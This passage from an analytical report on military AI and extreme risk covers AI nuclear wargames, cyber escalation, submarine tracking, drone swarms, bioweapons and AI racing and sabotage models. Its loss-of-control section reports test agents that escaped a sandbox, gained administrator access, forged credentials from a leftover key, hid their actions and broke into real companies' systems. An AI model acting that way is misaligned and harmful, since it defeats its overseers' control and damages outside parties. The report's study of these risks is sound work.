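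That game offered no nuclear options, but *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) made nuclear weapons central to its crises. It set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another and against copies of themselves in 21 games, with each model leading one of two fictional nuclear powers. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The thirty options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

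At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack. Claude used tactical weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom deterred the opponent, which backed down after only a quarter of them.

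Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 the most. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won three-quarters of the games. Payne suggests that training on human ratings had made the model reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. Outsiders cannot inspect the training to check this hypothesis. Whatever the explanation, a ministry that tested the model only in scenarios without deadlines would have thought it cautious.

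All-out nuclear war happened three times in the simulated games in *AI Arms and Influence*. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum. The paper explains this, but in places it also describes GPT-5.2 as willing to go that far. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises this inconsistency and adds that both games ended at once, so neither side could respond to the news that the escalation was unintended. During the false alarms of 1979 and 1983, people had a few minutes to look for the mistake and found it in that time.

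### What these games can show about a real command system

The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. Each turn, territory generally shifted towards the side that had taken the more escalatory action, and a side that gained enough territory won. The game counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn, so a player could launch alone and win. In the real world, the victim's submarines would fire back. The scoring mostly left out this threat of retaliation, which is a large part of what deters nuclear attack.

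League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found that rules of this kind may matter more than the model. The two analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute and let them set their own aims. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use began when the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times, and their players could write their own moves instead of picking from a menu, so they don't claim to know which difference was responsible. A few hundred runs with a single model would do much to answer that question.

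Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the training data. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts seldom appear in the texts models learn from. Both explanations could be true, since a model may have absorbed a coercive style of reasoning that appears only when someone gives it something to win.

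In the largest test so far, Jensen and colleagues asked eight models single questions instead of having them play a game. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the team varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, while the rate of choosing to threaten it ranged from 8 to 22 per cent across models.

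That figure is a rate per answer, whereas Payne's 95 per cent is a share of games, so the two are not directly comparable. A game in Payne's tournament lasted about sixteen turns with two players, which makes some thirty-one choices. If each choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include at least one. Repetition may therefore explain roughly half of the gap between the studies, and the scoring, the deadlines and the opponents' behaviour might explain the rest. A real crisis also involves repeated decisions, so a low rate per answer is less reassuring than it looks.

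The models' inconsistency is the more useful finding for anyone thinking of buying such a system. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others, and for DeepSeek the figure was 42 per cent. An aide who asked once would see a single confident answer without knowing that the next might recommend the opposite. Models also chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be sound, since states have different doctrines, and the paper avoids calling it bias.

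None of these experiments measures the probability of nuclear war. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, and Payne's tournament had no human players. Lamparth and colleagues did include human players, but their game had no nuclear options. The experiments also leave out the rest of a command system, including the staff who would rewrite the advice, secret intelligence, other advisers and the leader's own fear. Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models teach us about models but very little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. This is right, but a model that drafts options for a national security council would influence how people behave. Researchers still need to run a crisis game in which some officials take real-time advice from a model, and compare their decisions with those of officials who have no model.

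Some wargames have begun to use AI as the opponent of human players. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), people representing NATO countries played against a Russian team run by AI, and the organisers judged that AI could keep up an opponent's behaviour well enough to put real pressure on the human players. If officers rehearse crises this way, and the AI escalates too readily, they could come to expect the same from Russia.

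### Attacks on networks, and false information

AI can affect nuclear forces from outside, through the systems they depend on. Bases need electricity, and commanders need intelligence databases and civilian communications, so a failure in any of these could leave a nuclear power partly blind during a crisis. The Federation of American Scientists recommends independent review, audit logs and tests with human operators for AI both in nuclear systems and in systems close to them.

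Cyber operations are more dangerous because another party carries them out. Suppose one country sends an AI agent into a rival's military network to disable conventional air defences, and the same network carries warnings or orders for nuclear forces. The rival's engineers find the agent but can't tell whether it was sent to spy, disable the air defences or block a retaliatory launch, and they may need days to establish who sent it. Their leaders might put nuclear forces on alert as a precaution, which the first country would see and have to interpret. An agent that chooses its own path through a network could also enter a nuclear system that nobody had instructed it to enter.

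A third party could provoke a war between two nuclear powers, for example through a false-flag cyberattack. Maas and colleagues call this catalytic escalation. The risk of mistaking an attack on conventional forces for an attack on nuclear forces differs by country. It is lower for Britain, whose nuclear command systems support no conventional operations, and much higher for China, which has missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. In 2023, Maas and colleagues saw no evidence that states were systematically deploying AI-enabled cyber weapons, but the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 makes that finding less reassuring. AI also helps defenders find and repair flaws, and it remains unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more.

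False information influences leaders through public opinion as well as through their intelligence services. A convincing fake video of missiles leaving a base would probably not fool a government with its own satellites, but it could make it politically harder to wait for the satellite pictures. Fighting between nuclear powers can escalate before such corrections arrive. In May 2025, according to Perry World House, a conflict between India and Pakistan escalated within days to Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan. Reliable AI analysis would help here. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, drawing on the deterrence literature, notes that restraint becomes harder as each side knows less about the other's strength and resolve. Tools that inform both sides more accurately should therefore make restraint easier, except with one kind of knowledge.

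### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to strike back after an attack. States protect that ability mainly by hiding weapons in submarines at sea and on trucks that move between sites. Leaders who are sure that enough of these weapons would survive can wait to see whether a warning is real. Being able to wait is the best protection against most of the dangers above, but it lasts only while the weapons stay hidden.

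AI threatens concealment because finding a hidden weapon largely means sorting through data. Satellites and drones collect far more images than analysts can examine, and software can search those images for the shape of a launcher or the tracks it leaves. At sea, cheap autonomous vessels could follow submarines. Su and colleagues worry that better tracking of mobile launchers, combined with more accurate conventional missiles, could threaten a nuclear force without a nuclear attack.

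The larger a country's nuclear force, the more reliably an attacker would have to track it to destroy all of it. If a country had 100 mobile launchers and an attacker had a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one, ten would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be about one in 38,000. At 99 per cent, one would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be 37 per cent. Britain relies on keeping at least one of its four submarines on patrol. If only one were at sea, an attacker that could destroy the others in port and had a 90 per cent chance of finding and sinking that one would have a 90 per cent chance of destroying the whole deterrent.

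These calculations assume that each launcher survives or is destroyed independently of the others, which overstates the defender's chances of keeping some. A single advance, such as software that can detect launchers under a particular kind of camouflage, might expose all of them at once. The attacker's missile defences might also stop the few missiles that survived. The United States began expanding its missile defences in 2025 under the name Golden Dome.

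Tracking at anything like 99 per cent is very hard. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can move 20 kilometres between a satellite sighting and a missile's arrival half an hour later, so the attacker must track every launcher continuously and at the same time. Analysts have few images of real launchers with which to train the software. Submarines can hide anywhere in an ocean and outrun most small underwater drones. Defenders can also use AI to plan movements and place decoys where the attacker will search. A disarming strike by Russia or the United States against the other would remain a reckless gamble even with much better sensors, because both have large and varied arsenals.

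A smaller nuclear power has less room for error, and its leaders have to plan for what a rival may be able to do in ten years. They can build more warheads, spread launchers around the country during a crisis or prepare to fire on warning of an attack. All three make sense for a government that doubts its forces would survive, but preparing to fire on warning removes the delay that allowed people to catch the false alarms of the Cold War. A rival would find it difficult to reassure such a government, because a state that cannot find the other side's submarines has no simple way to prove it, and a state that can find them has good reason not to admit it. Even drones that only watch a rival's nuclear forces might look to that rival like preparation for a first strike.

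## Mass-casualty weapons, loss of control and the race for stronger AI

AI could also contribute to a non-nuclear catastrophe. An armed force could build autonomous or biological weapons that kill on the scale of nuclear weapons, or lose control of an AI system that it had given access to weapons or networks. Competition makes both more likely if it leads states to neglect safety, and it might lead one state to attack another's AI laboratories. There are no known near misses like the nuclear false alarms of 1979 and 1983, but in 2026 two AI companies disclosed a series of incidents involving loss of control.

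### Drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so a single operator can direct them all or they can operate without one. Kallenborn's *Swarming Drones* counts Israel's operation in May 2021 as the first use of a swarm in combat. Writing for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Kallenborn proposes classing armed, fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction because they can exceed any casualty threshold one might choose. The term usually means nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, but the definition a UN commission adopted in 1948 also includes future weapons with comparable destructive effects.

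A state could probably afford such a weapon. Anthony Aguirre assumes that half the drones fail, and his figures imply a price of $400 million for a million casualties. But Choussat (2026) reports that 75 per cent of some types now never reach their targets. At that rate, the attacker would need four million drones. If each cost $500 instead of $100, with the same doubling for delivery, the total would be $4 billion, which many defence ministries could still afford. A state with nuclear weapons would have little reason to spend that much on drones. Maas and colleagues cite estimates of $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean warhead, and the much cruder Hiroshima bomb killed at least 140,000 people. Drones would appeal more to a state that could not get uranium or plutonium.

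Delivery is harder than production. Most small drones fly for less than an hour, so an attacker must bring them close to the victims. In June 2025, after about a year and a half of preparation, Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia on lorries and hit bombers at several air bases. An attack with four million drones would be about 34,000 times as large, and the defenders would be very unlikely to miss the preparations. Kallenborn adds that swarms are vulnerable to information countermeasures, such as jamming. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that armies also need new doctrine and trained people to make full use of them.

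Jamming does seem to have pushed armies towards drones that can operate without a pilot, and Choussat concludes from this that few barriers remain. But an autonomous drone still has to cover the distance to its victims and get past closed doors. An attack that kills thousands of people, or a few tens of thousands, is much easier to imagine than one that kills a million.

A government attacking its own population mostly avoids the delivery problem, because the people live within range and have no air defences. Drones could also target individuals or members of one ethnic group without destroying the city, which no nuclear weapon can do. Maas and colleagues mention mass repression and genocide only briefly, as cases that need more research, but these may be the most plausible ways for autonomous weapons to kill on a very large scale. Kallenborn explains in The National Interest's *The U.S.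 Army's New Weapon of Mass Destruction* that the available defences make swarms a poorer deterrent than nuclear weapons, and so more of an offensive weapon.

A few drones that hit a nuclear power plant or spread a chemical or biological agent might do more harm than thousands of others. The death toll from such an attack would depend mainly on what the drones released.

### Biological weapons

An attacker using a contagious pathogen does not need a fleet of drones, because infected people spread it. Biological weapons are also cheap. A 1969 UN study estimated that causing one civilian casualty per square kilometre would cost an attacker about $1 with biological weapons, compared with $600 with chemical, $800 with nuclear and $2,000 with conventional weapons. Maas and colleagues cite this study but warn that it is old.

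A lack of skill has held most attackers back. They have to obtain a dangerous strain, grow it, keep it alive and spread it in a form that infects people. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo and killed nobody. It had used a harmless strain meant for animal vaccines.

AI could supply some of the missing knowledge. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 set of questions about practical laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 per cent, while expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions from their own specialities. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. But answering questions is easier than doing the laboratory work, which also takes practice, equipment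 and materials, and many suppliers of those materials screen orders. AI probably helps most where a group already has a laboratory but lacks expertise, as Aum did.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), an essay collection from RAND and Perry World House, the political scientist James Fearon considers this spread of mass-casualty weapons to individuals and small groups a greater danger from advanced AI than war between great powers. Governments have less need of AI to build such weapons. The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme without AI after joining the 1972 treaty that bans them.

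States have had another reason for restraint because a pathogen may infect the side that releases it. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) repeats this as a possible explanation for why states have so rarely used biological weapons. Even making them is dangerous. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. If AI helped a state design a pathogen that it believed it could control, its restraint would weaken, even if that belief was wrong.

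### Loss of control

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped a restricted test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. DW reported that the company said the models were trying to meet the goal of the test. A fuller report followed in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. In a separate test, another model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create an administrator credential. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) adds that some agents worked together, tampered with company systems or tried to hide what they had done.

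OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which Claude models had entered real systems belonging to three organisations. The models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a practice network to find a hidden piece of data. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines online. SecurityBrief reports that in the most serious case, the invented target company shared its name with a real website, and the model broke into the real company. Two of the three organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them.

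Anthropic later found a fourth incident. According to SecurityWeek, the model accidentally disabled its practice target, which made the exercise impossible to finish as intended, and tried to abandon the task. A flaw in the test stopped it from quitting, and it then entered an outside party's system.

These incidents are not evidence that AI systems have a goal of escaping. CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* reports Anthropic's view that its models did not deliberately try to get out or pursue aims of their own. The models were like soldiers on an exercise given live ammunition by mistake. OpenAI's case is more worrying because its models worked to get past the boundary and some hid their actions. Even so, they too were apparently trying to complete the task. Both companies regained control, so neither case meets the International AI Safety Report's strict definition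 of loss of control.

We also can't use the six runs to estimate how often this would happen elsewhere. Six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate depends on how many of the machines were online, and Anthropic later had to add to its count.

For armed forces, the incidents matter most where they plan to use AI agents in cyber operations. A military agent would deliberately attack real networks, which these models were supposed to do only in exercises. Its briefing could easily be wrong about what it was connected to or who owned a system. A company was attacked by mistake in these tests because of its name, and a similar error in war might hit a hospital, a neutral country or a network that also serves nuclear forces. The fourth incident shows that an agent also needs a way to abandon a task. Anthropic's model in that incident ran without its usual safety layers, and armed forces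 may likewise prefer models that refuse fewer orders. The tests may therefore resemble military use more closely than the public products do.

The lesson applies much less to systems with a narrow function. A drone that only recognises tanks cannot break into a bank's computers. An armed force can also physically disconnect a network, which is more reliable than a software boundary. But armed forces may be worse than companies at learning from each other's incidents. Anthropic looked for incidents only after OpenAI had published its own. If a military unit classified such an incident, others would not have that reason to look.

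To cause a catastrophe, an agent would need access to something far more destructive and enough time to act before its operators stopped it. Abilities such as concealing its actions and creating new credentials would help it gain that time.

### A model of racing

States and companies know about these dangers and could reduce them by moving more slowly. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears a rival will get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this idea.

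Several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

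Suppose two states have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If both chose complete safety, the stronger would win without risk, and the payoffs would be 1 and 0.5. But the weaker state could then cut its safety to just below 0.7, overtake its rival and raise its payoff from 0.5 to nearly 0.7. The stronger state has to cut safety in response, the weaker cuts again, and so on.

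They stop when the stronger state's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, which is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The weaker state's safety has then fallen to 0.3. It could win only by going lower still, for a payoff below 0.3, whereas letting its rival win gives it half of 0.6, or 0.3. The stronger state therefore wins, as it would have anyway, but with a 40 per cent chance of disaster, and the payoffs are now 0.6 and 0.3. Both states would have been better off with complete safety, if each could have trusted the other to stick to it.

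Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when chance sets each team's capability, anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. A higher μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
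| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More hostility makes the race more dangerous, and in these cases more competitors do too. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams do not know whether they are ahead or behind, because they have less reason to gamble. A team that knows it is weak may take risks to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides experimental support for this last pattern.

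Sharing the prize would help. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by the winner to give away part of its gains. In the example above, suppose the winner gave 40 per cent to causes that both sides valued as highly as their own success. Enmity would in effect fall from 0.5 to 0.3, and the stronger state would choose complete safety. However, the clause was designed for companies' profits, and a state cannot easily give away 40 per cent of a military advantage.

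The model's most doubtful assumption is that making a system safer always slows its development. Commanders do not want a weapon that disobeys them, so some work on control also makes a system more useful. The model also assumes a single race with one prize and no chance to correct a mistake, and its percentages are illustrations rather than forecasts.

### What rivals know about each other

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck affect the result, and use a number, m, for how decisive a small lead is. When m is 1, a state whose score is 0.1 ahead wins 52 per cent of the time. When m is 50, it wins 99 per cent of the time. A higher m generally makes the race more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves a state's chance of winning.

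It also determines whether openness helps. States that learn each other's strength may relax if they are far apart, or cut corners if they are close. In one high-enmity case that the paper plots, openness is safer than secrecy when m is below about 6, the level at which a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time, and more dangerous when m is higher.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find examples of both effects in the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Accurate information might have prevented that build-up. The launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, gave the Americans accurate information, and it set off a space race because they could see that they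 were only slightly behind. These cases illustrate the theory but do not test it, because they were chosen to fit it and domestic politics could explain much of what happened.

This result bears on a disagreement in the RAND collection. Sarah Kreps argues that the long period of uncertainty before advanced AI arrives is the main danger, so a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is the problem, because competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right, the transparency Kreps describes would help only where a small lead doesn't decide the race.

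*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the prospect of a disaster that hits everyone may not slow the race, however large the disaster would be. If a state expects its rival to race anyway, holding back would not avoid the disaster and would only ensure that the state comes second. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the premise that the rival will race anyway. It argues that racing makes the rival more likely to race, and that people overestimate the benefits of winning. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The main disagreement is over whether one state's restraint changes what the other does, which none of these models can settle.

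### Sabotage as a deterrent

A state that is losing the race can also try to stop the leader. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that great powers would do this, and called the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could attack without suffering devastating retaliation.

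The argument is that a state that alone had superintelligence could dominate all the others, so rivals watch for any project that comes close and will disable it, by cyberattack if possible and with missiles if necessary. Because every state expects this, none makes an open bid for dominance. Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack. To keep the stand-off stable, the three authors want rivals to communicate, monitor each other and put data centres far from cities.

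AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) questions whether states could see enough of each other's progress for such deterrence to work. Satellites and spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had cost much less than American ones. States might also have too many laboratories to watch, or too little time to respond to a breakthrough. Spying to monitor a rival's progress is also hard to distinguish from spying to steal its technology.

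Overestimating or underestimating a rival's AI progress could be disastrous. A government might bomb buildings where a rival is stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, or miss a new design and find itself outmatched. If each side fears that the other is about to strike, both have a reason to strike first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* points to another assumption, that there is a stage of progress at which outsiders can both detect a project and interrupt it in time.

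Escalation is the more serious objection. The Stuxnet malware, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, damaged centrifuges in Iran around 2010 without starting a war, but Iran had no nuclear weapons. An attack on a large data centre in China or the United States would be an attack on a nuclear power. In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller observes that a victim of covert sabotage may not be able to tell who was responsible, which weakens any threat to retaliate. A victim might also blame a foreign power for something its own AI did. OpenAI's own agents tampered with its systems in 2026, and a government whose laboratory suffered something similar during a crisis might well suspect an attack from abroad.

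*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. On this view, the urge to sabotage will exist with or without MAIM, and MAIM is a way to manage it. This is a fair answer to people who accept that such an advantage is possible, but Fearon does not. Fearon argues that even very advanced AI could not guarantee the destruction of another country's nuclear forces, because nobody could test the attack under real conditions and the defender could add decoys or disconnect its systems. The country with the AI lead would therefore still be vulnerable to retaliation. But Mueller's reply applies to Fearon as well: a government may attack because it believes that a rival is about to become invulnerable, even if it is wrong.

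### Whether AI will spread slowly

Others reject the idea of a sudden, decisive lead. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to reorganise their work before they can benefit. If so, armies and governments will have time to notice problems and adapt. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, similarly sees much hype about military AI, especially in the technology sector.

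Maas and colleagues list several good reasons to expect armed forces to adopt AI slowly: procurement rules that suit tanks better than software, commanders who lose enthusiasm after a visible failure, and military standards of robustness that consumer products don't meet. In 2023 they expected military AI to look "relatively mundane" for the next few years, with use in logistics and training ahead of use in combat.

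Events since then have gone partly the other way. Four AI companies had Pentagon contracts within three years of ChatGPT's release, and a small American team using the Maven system had matched a far larger targeting cell. Ukraine went from buying drones in small batches to building millions a year. War speeds up adoption, and armies can install a new model without building a new aircraft, which also speeds it up. Full autonomy has spread more slowly, and people still direct most drones.

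Slow diffusion also protects less against extreme risks than against most others, because it only limits how many organisations use a technology, and a single user may be enough to cause a disaster. Axios reports that a research model OpenAI had kept for internal use was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

The argument also depends on how quickly institutions adapt, and they have been slow in this field. The parties to the CCW began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, and their experts have until 2028 to draft an instrument.

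## The argument for including extreme risks in military policy, and the objections

If institutions adapt slowly, defence ministries have to decide whether to plan for a catastrophe before there is much evidence about how one would happen. The case for planning has four premises:

1. The chance of a catastrophe through military AI is not negligible.
2. Armed forces are a distinct source of this risk, because they work in secret, make some decisions in minutes and are exempt from most civilian rules on AI.
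3. Rules meant to keep targeting lawful do not reduce the risk.
4. A government can reduce it through its own military policy at an acceptable cost.

If all four are true, military policy should address extreme risk explicitly. The argument does not depend on a catastrophe being likely or on AI being able to cause human extinction.

### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Any estimate of the risk is speculative, because no military AI system has yet caused a catastrophe. Surveys show how much experts disagree. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the answers that 1,321 AI researchers gave in 2023. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-round survey of 272 specialists in AI risk in late 2025, in which they could read one another's anonymous reasons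 and revise their answers. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey about nuclear war from any cause, answered by 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions.

| Group | Outcome | Estimate | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date given | 5% (median) | 0% to 70% (middle nine-tenths of answers) |
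| AI risk specialists | Weapons and cyberattacks that use AI cause a catastrophe by 2030 | 21% (mean) | 15% to 27.5% (confidence interval for the mean) |
| Nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people by 2045 | 5% (median) | 1% to 18.5% (middle half of answers) |
| Superforecasters | Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people by 2045 | 1% (median) | 0.15% to 2.3% (middle half of answers) |

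None of these questions is about military AI alone. The 21 per cent figure comes closest, but it includes attacks by criminals and lone individuals. It also treats any loss above $100 billion as a catastrophe, even if nobody dies, so ten attacks as costly as NotPetya would together qualify. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of about 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent for 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers.

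Individual estimates vary even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 per cent, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. The paper found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Learning about the subject may cause concern, but people who are already concerned are also more likely to study it.

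Researchers who have worked at AI companies tend to give high estimates of the risk. According to *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 per cent without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if governments neither regulate AI nor coordinate a slowdown. Averaging these estimates would make no sense because they cover different periods and conditions. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models and got a median of 10 per cent, but this doesn't help, because the models had probably learned from published surveys of people.

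Estimates of the chance of extinction are much lower than estimates of the chance of catastrophe, at least for nuclear war. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* reports on a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave a 4 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would cause a catastrophe by 2100, and a 0.074 per cent chance that they would cause extinction. Nuclear experts gave 8 and 0.55 per cent. AI accounts for more of the estimated extinction risk than nuclear war does. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that the average estimate for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 on the forecasting site Metaculus was 5 per cent in March 2026, and that about 3 points of that came from AI. A ministry that doubts these extinction estimates still has to consider the danger of nuclear war, which is much better understood.

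Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reply that the estimates need not be accurate, because it is often enough to know that the risk exceeds some low value. Combining published figures, they put the average American's chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster at about 1 per cent over the next decade. Even if that figure is ten times too high, the risk is about the same as that of dying in a car accident.

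This answers the objection for catastrophes in general, but there is less evidence on how much military AI adds to the risk. In 2024, CNAS judged that existing deep-learning systems did not yet significantly change the catastrophic risk in any one field. The median participant in the nuclear survey would not have changed their forecast after learning that missile submarines had become easier to detect, which counts against one of the main worries about AI and deterrence. The false alarms of the Cold War and the AI agents that broke into real networks in 2026 are evidence for a greater risk. The chance of a catastrophe through military AI is therefore hard to dismiss, but nobody has a sound basis for estimating it.

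Even a rough number is more useful than a vague phrase. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at 30 per cent but told President Kennedy it was "a fair chance". Williams and colleagues cite a later account in which Kennedy took this to mean the odds were good.

### Whether armed forces are already more careful

Military engineers had strict safety standards long before AI companies existed, which is a reason to doubt that armed forces need special attention. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, by Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, describes these standards. The American military standard MIL-STD-882 requires engineers to eliminate hazards where they can, reduce the rest, and compare what remains with a threshold for acceptable risk. Engineers of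 safety-critical systems also use safety integrity levels, which limit how often a safety function may fail when it is needed. The strictest level allows no more than one failure in 10,000 times. But AI companies promise that their models will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or giving a number.

Such standards are hard to apply to AI. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 consecutive trials without a failure. They can do this for a valve, but for software that interprets a nuclear attack warning, nearly all the trials would have to be simulations, and the result would hold only for situations similar to those simulated. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, note that a model's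 performance can fall sharply after changes that a person would consider irrelevant. A targeting system tested only in the European countryside might do badly in the tropics, even if its training data included tropical scenes.

Armed forces may also set their own standards aside. Khlaaf and West report that a Pentagon task force on generative AI assessed the general abilities of models instead of following the established method of studying how they might fail in a particular military use. The task force ended with the creation of a unit for rapid experimentation. Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues, in *The UK Defence AI Strategy*, saw a similar tension in Britain, where the Ministry of Defence wanted to adopt AI "at pace" while relying on safety procedures that are often inadequate for it.

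Strict engineering therefore weakens the premise only where armed forces apply it to AI, and outsiders often can't check whether they do. Khlaaf and West point out that outsiders can't see how a model was made because of company secrecy, or how it is used because of military classification. This makes armed forces a distinct source of risk, though not necessarily a greater one than companies, since the best-documented cases of AI agents becoming hard to control happened at OpenAI and Anthropic.

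### What the laws of war already prevent

Targeting rules may also reduce extreme risks. A state that took its duty of precaution seriously would not field a weapon whose behaviour it could not predict. If its lawyers stopped a drone that might fire on a bus, they might also stop one that would fire on a rival's patrol and start a war. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say the most common view in defence policy is a related one, that AI weapons are an extension of ordinary automation and that existing rules on testing, training and robust design are enough for them.

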